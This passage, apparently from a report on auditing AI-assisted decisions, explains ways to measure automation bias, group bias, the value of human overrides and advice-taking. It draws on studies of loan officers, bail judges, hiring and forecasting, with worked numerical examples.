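Neither test shows how much harm the wrong advice did, because both compare wrong advice with right advice. That gap has two parts:

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with none) + (accuracy with none − accuracy with wrong advice)

The benefit from good advice is useful reliance, and the harm from bad advice is automation bias. If the Pakistani physicians would have diagnosed 76% of the cases correctly without advice, each effect accounted for about half of the 29-point gap. If they would have diagnosed only 62% correctly, the whole gap came from good advice. An auditor therefore needs a third condition, in which staff decide the same files with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence of harm from a simulated test in which wrong advice pushed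 the accuracy of 223 health professionals below its starting level.

The lender's table from the beginning of the report contains all the figures needed:

| | Files where the tool is right | Files where the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 80 | 20 |
| Officers right without the advice | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) |
| Officers right with the advice | 66 (82.5%) | 4 (20%) |
| Effect of the advice | +7.5 points | −30 points |

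If the tool is right on a share *a* of files, the net effect in percentage points is:

net effect = 7.5 × *a* − 30 × (1 − *a*)

This is zero at *a* = 0.8, the lender's actual case. At *a* = 0.95 the advice would raise accuracy by about 5.6 points. But if the auditor planted errors in half the files, as Qazi and colleagues did, the test would show a loss of 11.25 points, even though the lender's tool does no net harm in use. The auditor should report the two effects separately and then weight them by the tool's real error rate, because the test's raw average mostly reflects how many errors the auditor planted.

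The weighting assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. The lender's tool tends to fail on files that officers also find hard, which is why officers get only 50% of those files right without advice. If an auditor plants errors on easy files, officers will catch more of them than they would of the tool's real ones. It is better to reuse the tool's past mistakes, or at least to plant errors that match them in difficulty and plausibility.

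Counting only the errors that staff catch is also misleading, because someone who rejects all advice catches every error. The lender's officers reject the tool's advice on four of the 20 files where it is wrong (20%) and on 14 of the 80 where it is right (17.5%). They can hardly tell good advice from bad, so training them simply to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more good advice at almost the same rate as bad.

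A test also needs enough planted errors to measure the catch rate. If officers catch four out of 20, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Measuring a rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors, spread over many officers.

The timing of errors also matters. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later. The mammography test began with ten correct suggestions, which may have made readers more trusting. An auditor should put the errors at random positions and check whether staff respond differently after the first one.

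Airports have long tested screeners this way during live work. Real weapons are so rare in hand luggage that a screener's ordinary record gives almost no evidence of whether they would notice one. Software therefore inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. The software notifies screeners when they have flagged or missed an inserted picture, and after a flag they check the bag again without it. The airport gets a running estimate of its detection rate, and screeners get practice and feedback that they would not get from real threats alone.

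An organisation could do the same by inserting occasional wrong recommendations into real work. Their rarity would be an advantage, because staff whose tool is wrong once in 100 cases may have stopped looking for mistakes, and a short test full of errors would not reveal that. The radiologists, for example, met an error in 30% of their later cases. But unlike a projected weapon, which leaves the passenger's bag unchanged, wrong advice on a real file can change what happens to an applicant.

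### Files that differ in one feature

An auditor can test for group bias without knowing the right decision, because two files that are identical except for the applicant's sex or ethnic origin should get the same decision. The auditor gives one version to some officers and the other to the rest, so that nobody sees both and guesses the purpose.

The auditor runs the test with and without the advice to measure its effect. Suppose officers without advice approve 62% of files with names common in the majority and 58% of the same files with names common in a minority. With the advice, they approve 64% and 54%. The advice has therefore increased the bias from four percentage points to ten. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few hiring experiments have compared the fairness of people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

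The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest of these tests, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants for a simulated job and loan. The job was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the loan, each applicant received 100 units, which became 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of tool to predict the results. The generic tool used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The fair tool used neither characteristic.

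Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic tool, the fair tool or no tool. The researchers told them which tool they had and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The applicants in a pair differed in several ways, so the researchers used regression to separate the effects of gender and nationality from the rest. This isolates those effects less cleanly than changing one feature would, but the applicants' results were real.

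Even when the tool strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They followed the fair and generic tools equally often. Bankers without a tool got back an average of 109.1 units on each loan of 100, and bankers with the generic tool got back 109.8. Always following that tool would have returned 119.8. That figure probably overstates the tool's performance, because the tool was trained on the same 528 applicants.

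This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without a tool, the professionals slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair tool. With the generic tool, choices moved further towards men, and fewer Italians were chosen. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes a new bias against women, but the detailed analysis in the full report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals. The fair tool did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians. Low reliance on a tool therefore doesn't guarantee protection from its biases, and a fair tool doesn't necessarily correct the biases of the people who use it.

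The professionals had little insight into these effects. Those who said they relied on the tool were no more likely than the others to follow it, and users of the generic tool rated it as fair as users of the fair tool rated theirs. In later interviews, 13 of them prioritised their employer's interests over challenging its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed the AI's advice much more closely. They recruited 528 members of the US public online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified, included as an attention check. The four qualified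 candidates were about equally good, based on other participants' earlier ratings of their work histories. Choosing three of these four meant picking more from one group than the other.

| What the simulated AI recommended | Choices favouring white candidates, high-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
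| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The researchers based the strength of the preference in the third row on tests of three real language models. Where the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. All of the severe effects differ significantly from both baselines, but not all of the moderate ones do. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington's news service that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious (*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

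About half of the choices would have favoured white candidates without the advice, so the 90% figure represents a shift of about 41 percentage points. The candidates were also equally good by design, so participants had little besides the advice to help them choose. They received a flat fee and faced no consequences for choosing badly. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in quality, and the professionals had money at stake and followed the advice far less. The American result is probably a better guide to how advice affects close calls, which make up most of many shortlists, and the European result to how it affects ordinary choices.

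It is also hard to change only one feature of a case. Names can suggest social class as well as ethnic origin, so Wilson and colleagues added membership of student and heritage associations to the résumés. But they named a racial group only in the non-white candidates' student associations, so those résumés differed in more than the candidate's origin. An auditor should use several names and signals for each group, and ask other people beforehand what each one suggests to them.

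### How a biased choice can pass a bias audit

New York City requires a bias test, but only of the AI tool. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States.

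The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 0.90. For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, but many employers use the four-fifths rule from 1978 federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

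Suppose an employer's recruiters, working without the tool, would interview 40 of the men and 34 of the women. With the tool they interview 45 men and 27 women:

| | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| Recruiters interview without the tool | 40 | 34 | 0.85 |
| Recruiters interview with the tool | 45 | 27 | 0.60 |

The tool passes, but showing its advice has made the final choice much more unequal. This could happen if recruiters accepted a recommendation for a man but looked for reasons to doubt one for a woman. They interview 38 of the 40 recommended men and only 24 of the 36 recommended women, then add seven men and three women the tool did not recommend. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found no sign that a fair tool gave people's own preferences more influence. The example therefore illustrates what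 an audit of the tool would miss, but the harm may be uncommon.

A tool can also pass because its biases cancel out across jobs. In one condition that Wilson and colleagues tested, the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones. Their figures can be used to calculate the impact ratio for an employer with one vacancy of each kind. A participant who favours white candidates picks both of them and one of the two non-white candidates. If 90.4% of participants do this, white candidates have a 95% chance of an interview and non-white candidates have a 55% chance.

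| | White | Non-white | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends, both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| People choose, high-status job | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| People choose, low-status job | 57% | 93% | 0.61 |
| People choose, both jobs together | 76% | 74% | 0.97 |

This tool would get a perfect ratio in an audit that pools the two jobs. It would pass even an audit of people's final choices, unless the auditor calculated the ratio separately for each job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes Stanford research that found real hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

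Many advisory tools may fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if staff rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can argue that its tool needs no audit because recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. That description could be unreliable, since many participants in Wilson and colleagues' study who called the advice unimportant followed it anyway.

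The law remains in force, and the city is under pressure to enforce it. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one. The city's department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff, to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally.

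Stricter enforcement would produce more audits of the same kind. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 instead prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer that wants to know whether its own use is discriminatory would learn more from comparing choices made with and without the tool's advice, job by job, than from the tool's impact ratio.

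### Artificial stakes and real applicants

People may behave differently in a test than at work. With nothing at stake, they may accept the AI's advice just to finish sooner, so the test overstates automation bias. If they know that someone is checking, they may read every file closely, and the test then understates it. Paying participants for good results, as Gaudeul and colleagues did, reduces the first problem but doesn't reproduce a loan officer's fear of a bad loan or a doctor's concern for a patient.

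Researchers often deal with the second problem by hiding the study's purpose. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and saved time, and revealed the real purpose at the end. An employer that deceives its staff risks losing their trust. It could instead announce that some files in the coming months will be tests, without saying which, and mix them into the ordinary queue. The auditor can then compare how long officers spend on test files and real ones, and how often they override the tool on each. If officers spend twice as long on the test files, they have probably recognised them.

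Results from such tests should not count towards anyone's pay or discipline. Officers who fear punishment for missing a planted error can protect themselves by rejecting more advice, including good advice on real applications. Giving several officers the same test file also shows how much their decisions differ.

Planted errors must not affect real people, and the simplest safeguard is to use only invented or closed files. Invented files need enough detail to look real, and the software must stop them from triggering a payment, a credit check or a letter. If the organisation has to use live files, the software should hold each decision while it reveals the error, shows the tool's true recommendation and asks the officer to decide again. Even then, the officer's first answer may influence the second, so a colleague who never saw the false advice should make the final decision. This delay is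 unacceptable in urgent medical cases.

Someone outside the team should keep a list of every planted error and confirm that each has been reversed. The organisation also has to remove the test files from its records before it retrains the tool or calculates its default rate. An officer who has just missed a planted error may distrust sound advice on the next real application. The auditor can check for this by comparing how often officers override the tool immediately after a test and at other times, and should plant fewer errors if the difference is large.

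## Evidence from logs, overrides and staggered roll-outs

Many organisations call in an auditor only after everyone has the tool. They have never withheld the advice at random, and their main evidence is a record of what the tool recommended and what staff then did. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) identifies the central difficulty with these records, which is that they come from the same decision system the organisation wants to evaluate. An auditor can still learn from them if something close to chance determined who got the advice or which member of staff handled each case.

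### What the log needs to record

| Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and score, exactly as displayed | To identify overrides and find cases close to a threshold |
| The time the advice appeared, or a note that it failed to | To exclude decisions that staff made before seeing it |
| The decision, its time and who made it | To compare officers with one another |
| How the case reached that officer | To check whether chance decided it |
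| The reason for any override | To test whether the reason predicts the outcome |
| The version of the tool | To avoid mixing the effects of different tools |
| The outcome and its date | To score the decision |

Failures to display are worth recording because they create comparisons that nobody planned, as they did in the Colorado child welfare trial.

Auditing a language model's advice requires a fuller log, because the advice depends on what the user typed. An officer who asks why the lender should refuse an applicant may get a different answer from one who asks for a neutral assessment. The log has to include the question, any attached documents and the whole answer. Someone also has to judge whether the decision followed the advice, since an answer of several paragraphs may not contain a clear recommendation. The expert panel in the Penda Health trial did this for red alerts. It also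 rated the advice, because without that rating a low rate of compliance could have reflected either good or bad judgement.

Even a complete log is better evidence of what officers add to the tool's advice than of how much that advice helps them. When the tool and the officer both approve an application, the auditor can't tell whether the officer would have approved it without the advice.

### Why followed and overridden advice are not comparable

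Suppose the lender ran no trial and has only a log of 1,000 advised applications:

| Tool recommends | Officer decides | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | 640 | 48 (7.5%) |
| Refusal | Approval (override) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Approval | Refusal (override) | 60 | Unknown |
| Refusal | Refusal | 260 | Unknown |

Loans that officers made against the tool's advice defaulted at almost three times the rate of the others. The tool had rated those 40 applicants as risky, so they would probably have defaulted more often whoever approved them, and the higher rate doesn't show that the overrides lost the lender money. If the officers had followed the advice and refused all 40, the lender would have avoided eight defaults and lost 32 good borrowers. The overrides were therefore worthwhile if losing a good borrower costs more than a quarter as much as a bad loan. The log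 can't show whether the other 60 overrides were right, because none of those applicants got a loan.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those released on its advice. But those released against its advice had fewer past arrests and convictions than the high-risk defendants whom judges detained, and were less likely to be homeless. Their outcomes therefore don't show how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

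A common response is to compare only cases that look alike on file. This works if the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore information the file lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible results when a judge may have seen more than the algorithm. To get a single estimate, it has to assume that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes would have had the same distribution as the observed ones.

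Hospitals have long had this problem with diagnostic tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart conditions from electrocardiograms, explains that doctors establish a definite diagnosis only for patients they choose to test. A tool's accuracy among those patients can differ substantially from its accuracy among all patients who arrive with chest pain.

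The four methods below look for variation that does not depend on staff judgement about individual cases. Each needs its own assumption.

### Staggered roll-outs

If a tool reaches some offices before others, an auditor can use the offices still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose average job tenure rises from 100 to 130 days in offices that adopt a hiring test, and from 90 to 105 days in offices that have not yet adopted it. The auditor would then attribute 15 of the 30 extra days to the test. This assumes that tenure would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the test.

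Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used this method at 15 firms that hired people for a low-skilled service job similar to call centre work or data entry. The median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

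The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about two-thirds of them before testing began. Testing increased tenure by just over 25% and the share of hires who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points. The effect seemed to grow with time, perhaps because recruiters were learning to use the ratings. Since each office had vacancies to fill, the researchers could judge its choices by the people it hired, without knowing how rejected applicants would have done.

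The main risk with this method is that an organisation changes something else at the same time. A firm that buys a hiring test may also raise pay or improve training. The test's supplier knew of no such changes at these firms, but acknowledged that it might not have heard of every change. The estimate also barely changed when Hoffman and colleagues controlled for local unemployment, yearly changes within each firm and existing trends at each location. An auditor should also avoid comparing late adopters with early ones, because if the early offices are still improving, the tool will seem to help the late offices less than it does.

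### Cases on either side of a threshold

Many tools turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed threshold. Suppose the lender's tool recommends refusal for any risk score above 30. Applicants who score 29 and 31 are nearly identical, but officers see opposite advice about them.

| Per 100 applicants | Score 29 (approve) | Score 31 (refuse) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 60 | −20 |
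| Approved and defaulted | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Approved and repaid | 68 | 52 | −16 |

A recommendation to refuse therefore prevents four defaults and loses 16 good borrowers. As in the randomised trial, the unknown outcomes of the refused applicants cancel out.

This comparison requires that nothing else changes at the threshold, such as the loan limit or the need for a manager's signature, and that nobody adjusts the inputs to get an applicant under it. The result applies only to borderline cases. The tool could be very useful for applicants who score 80 and useless for those who score 30. This example also compares two kinds of advice, rather than advice with no advice.

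According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges in Kentucky already saw a risk score for each defendant when, in June 2011, they also began receiving a recommendation for those who scored below a cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to compare decisions made with and without a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) emphasises in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not.

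Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Staff may therefore follow a tool to protect themselves, so compliance is not evidence that their decisions are better. Other evidence suggests that pressure on judges affects how they use advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

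Judges may also apply the same recommendation differently to different groups. Stanford Rewired's *Encoded Bias* describes a 2019 study in Kentucky which found that judges more often used their discretion to set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. An auditor can look for this in a log by comparing groups' override rates in cases with the same score and recommendation. A difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish bias by itself, because the cases may differ in ways the score leaves out.

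### Lenient and strict decision-makers

When cases are assigned at random, differences between officers can serve as a natural experiment, and those differences can be large. Leslie cites a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received cases at random, in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

An auditor can use such differences to estimate the outcomes that are missing. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random, and the stricter ones see fewer defaults among the loans they approve:

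| Share of applications approved | Default rate on approved loans |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 16% |

If the line continues to the point where everyone gets a loan, 160 of every 1,000 applicants would default. Officers who approve 700 see 70 defaults, so 90 of the 300 applicants they refuse would have defaulted and 210 would have repaid. The 210 is an estimate of wrongful refusals, which the randomised trial could not measure.

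*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* sets out the three assumptions that studies of this kind usually need. Cases must be assigned to decision-makers at random. The decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails if lenient loan officers also offer easier terms. The third assumption, monotonicity, is that a stricter judge would detain anyone a more lenient judge would detain. This effectively requires all judges to rank defendants in the same way.

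Angelova and colleagues found good evidence against monotonicity. Judges who released similar shares of defendants had very different misconduct rates, so some were better than others at identifying risk. Their method does not assume monotonicity. They extrapolated the misconduct rate that would result from releasing every defendant below a given risk score. They repeated this at many scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate, so any difference comes from how well the judge ranks defendants.

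The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, or any other use of the chance assignment of cases, the same data were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges being worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had unusually good data for extrapolating because, for most of the scores they examined, many judges released nearly everyone below that score. A lender whose most generous officer approves half of applicants would have to extrapolate much further.

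### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method that avoids extending the line at all. Contraction, as *The Selective Labels Problem* calls it, starts with the most lenient decision-maker, for whom the fewest outcomes are missing, and uses the tool to make that person's decisions stricter. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applications at random. Officer A approves 90, of whom 12 default. Officer B approves 70, of whom eight default. The auditor then takes these steps:

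1. Rank A's 90 approved applicants by the tool's estimate of risk.
2. Remove the 20 riskiest, leaving 70, the same number that B approved.
3. Count the defaults among those 70. If the 20 removed applicants include seven of the 12 defaulters, five remain.
4. Compare the five with B's eight.

When the tool tightens A's decisions so that A and B approve the same number of loans, A has three fewer defaults than B and three more good borrowers. The auditor has an outcome for every loan in the comparison. In practice each officer would need far more than 100 applications, because a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

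This tests the tool working after Officer A, who had already refused ten people. The tool alone might have approved some of them. Suppose its own best 70 included four of those ten. It would then approve only 66 of the applicants A approved. If one of the four it dropped to make room had defaulted, four known defaults would remain, and the four applicants without outcomes could add up to four more. The tool alone would therefore have between four and eight defaults, compared with B's eight. That range widens as A refuses more of the people the tool would approve. Contraction also can't test any policy that approves more applicants than A did.

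Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what an algorithm could achieve in bail decisions. In one of the paper's simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

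These figures are often the strongest argument for buying a tool, but they estimate what would happen if the algorithm's ranking determined who went to jail, not if it only advised a judge.

### Do overrides add value?

Hoffman and colleagues examined this by comparing managers who overruled a hiring test at different rates. Those who overrule it more often should make better hires if managers do so only when they know something useful, and worse hires if they do so because of bias or mistaken beliefs.

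They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has hired the yellow over the four remaining greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 18, which would result from hiring three yellows, each over six greens. The exception rate is therefore 4 ÷ 18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study.

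Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers, although they had output data for only about a quarter of hires. More seriously, they could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the study would count several exceptions where there were none. A manager might also make exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. The researchers compared managers within the same location to reduce these problems, but that doesn't eliminate them.

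Angelova and colleagues had better data for evaluating overrides, with 37,855 cases assigned almost at random to 62 judges. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Their decisions led to misconduct rates that were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better.

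They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is less secure than the main finding. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The main finding hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, or when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

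A field experiment is a useful check on these studies because unrecorded differences between cases are much less likely to bias its results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. They found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchants' knowledge matters more.

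Like the observational studies, the experiment found an average loss from overrides, but it comes from a different industry and can't confirm the size of the loss in hiring or bail. In the Credit2B trial described earlier, by contrast, giving suppliers more freedom to adjust the recommendations improved their customers' later payments on average.

### Forecast value added

Companies that forecast demand have a simple routine for scoring overrides. Software predicts how much of each product customers will buy, and planners and other departments then adjust the figure. Forecast value added is the reduction in error at each step:

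value added = error before the step − error after the step

Doherty (2024) describes the aim as eliminating waste and improving accuracy by evaluating the contributions of different departments. An invented example shows how it works:

| Step | Average error | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the same sales as last month | 30% | |
| Statistical forecast | 22% | +8 points |
| Planner's adjustment | 20% | +2 points |
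| Sales department's adjustment | 24% | −4 points |

This company should keep the planner's adjustment and ask why the sales department's makes the forecast worse. The calculation is easy because the forecast doesn't affect whether customers buy the product, so the company can score both the original and the adjusted forecast against the same sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

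Where companies measure demand by sales, downward adjustments may have less of an advantage than they appear to. If a planner cuts a forecast and the shop then runs out of stock, recorded sales will be low and the cut will look accurate. Average error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although running out of a medicine may do far more harm than storing too much of it. A company can correct for this by weighting each kind of error by the harm it causes.

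The usual remedy for harmful adjustments is to make fewer of them. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin reported excessive adjustment and asked whether planners would lose any accuracy by making half as many adjustments. Companies can also keep the adjustments and correct their errors. Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical correction for planners' habitual bias improved the adjusted forecasts. In *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, van Hove (2024) reports research by Brau and colleagues on integrative judgment learning, which combines planners' judgement with an algorithm's forecast. This method outperformed ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

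### Bad judgement or information the tool lacks

Researchers disagree about how much freedom staff should have to override a tool. Average results in hiring, bail and demand forecasting favour limits. But even where overrides make outcomes worse on average, overrides by some staff, or in some kinds of case, may still improve them, and a ban would lose those gains. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew better.

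The override rate doesn't help decide between these views. In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. A more informative test is to train a model to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone, then compare the judge with that model. A judge who does better than the model must be adding something useful that the records lack. The better judges outperformed their models, while the worse judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that whatever influenced the worse judges beyond the recorded facts was mostly noise.

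The better and worse judges also responded to different things. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A lender could run a similar check by testing whether officers refuse more low-risk applicants in the week after an unrelated borrower defaults on a large loan.

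Auditors can also compare outcomes across the reasons officers record for overriding the tool. Suppose officers approve 200 loans against the tool's advice because they have visited the business, and another 200 because the applicant "seems reliable". If the first group defaults at 8% and the second at 20%, and the tool had rated both equally risky, visits probably provide information that the tool should have. Officers must record the reason before they know the outcome, or they may choose one that fits it.

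The bail study suggests that an organisation may struggle to identify its best staff so that only they can override the tool. Judges' skill did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between their estimated performance in the first and second halves of their cases after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on, even with an average of about 610 cases each. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were less likely to be among the better ones. A lender with 24 officers would do better to restrict overrides by type of case or reason than by officer, because it can then pool decisions from all 24.

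## Decision journals and judgments recorded before the advice

The lender can learn from its logs because its 24 officers make thousands of similar decisions. The board deciding whether to enter a new market has no similar decisions to draw on, and the same is true of most acquisitions, senior appointments and large investments. By the time the results arrive, the directors may misremember what they expected, and reviewers will be prone to outcome bias.

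A decision journal deals with part of this problem. Decision-makers make a dated record of a choice, their reasons for it and the probabilities they assign to possible outcomes, before they know the result. If they also record their judgment before seeing the AI's advice, an auditor can see what changed afterwards.

### What an entry holds

The board's entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
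|---|---|
| Options considered | Enter now, wait a year, or license the product to a local firm |
| Reasons | Two large customers want a local supplier |
| Forecast and date | Sales there will reach $5 million in 2028 |
| Judgment before the advice | Enter; 60% chance that the forecast comes true |
| The advice | Enter; 80% chance |
| Final judgment | Enter; 75% chance |
| What would count as being wrong | Sales below $5 million in 2028, or no order from either customer by the end of 2027 |

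Before any of the directors opens the advice, they have to save their first judgments in a form that nobody can edit. Each should write their own, because the first person to speak in a meeting can influence everyone else. Each entry must also record the exact question and the version of the AI system. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o when both had the same information.

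A forecast should be clear enough that people who disagreed about the decision would still agree on whether it came true. Another weakness of the sales forecast is that nobody can score it if the board stays out of the market. The directors can add forecasts that can be scored either way, such as whether a competitor will open there by the end of 2027.

In this journal entry, the board favoured entering before it received the advice. Afterwards, the directors still favoured entering and were more confident. Two years later, they might well remember this differently.

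### Measuring influence and accuracy

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

The board moved 15 of the 20 points, so its weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway makes sense if the two estimates are independent and equally accurate. The board moved a long way by that standard. It was right to do so if the AI's estimate was much better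 than its own, but the auditor can't judge that from the size of the move alone.

An average weight can also hide differences between directors. If six of eight directors adopt the advice completely and two ignore it, the average is 0.75, the same as if all eight had moved three-quarters of the way towards it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that in some studies people more often rejected the advice outright. The auditor should therefore look at each director's weight. The measure also becomes erratic when the first judgment is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 60%, receives advice of 62% and ends at 65% has a weight of 2.5.

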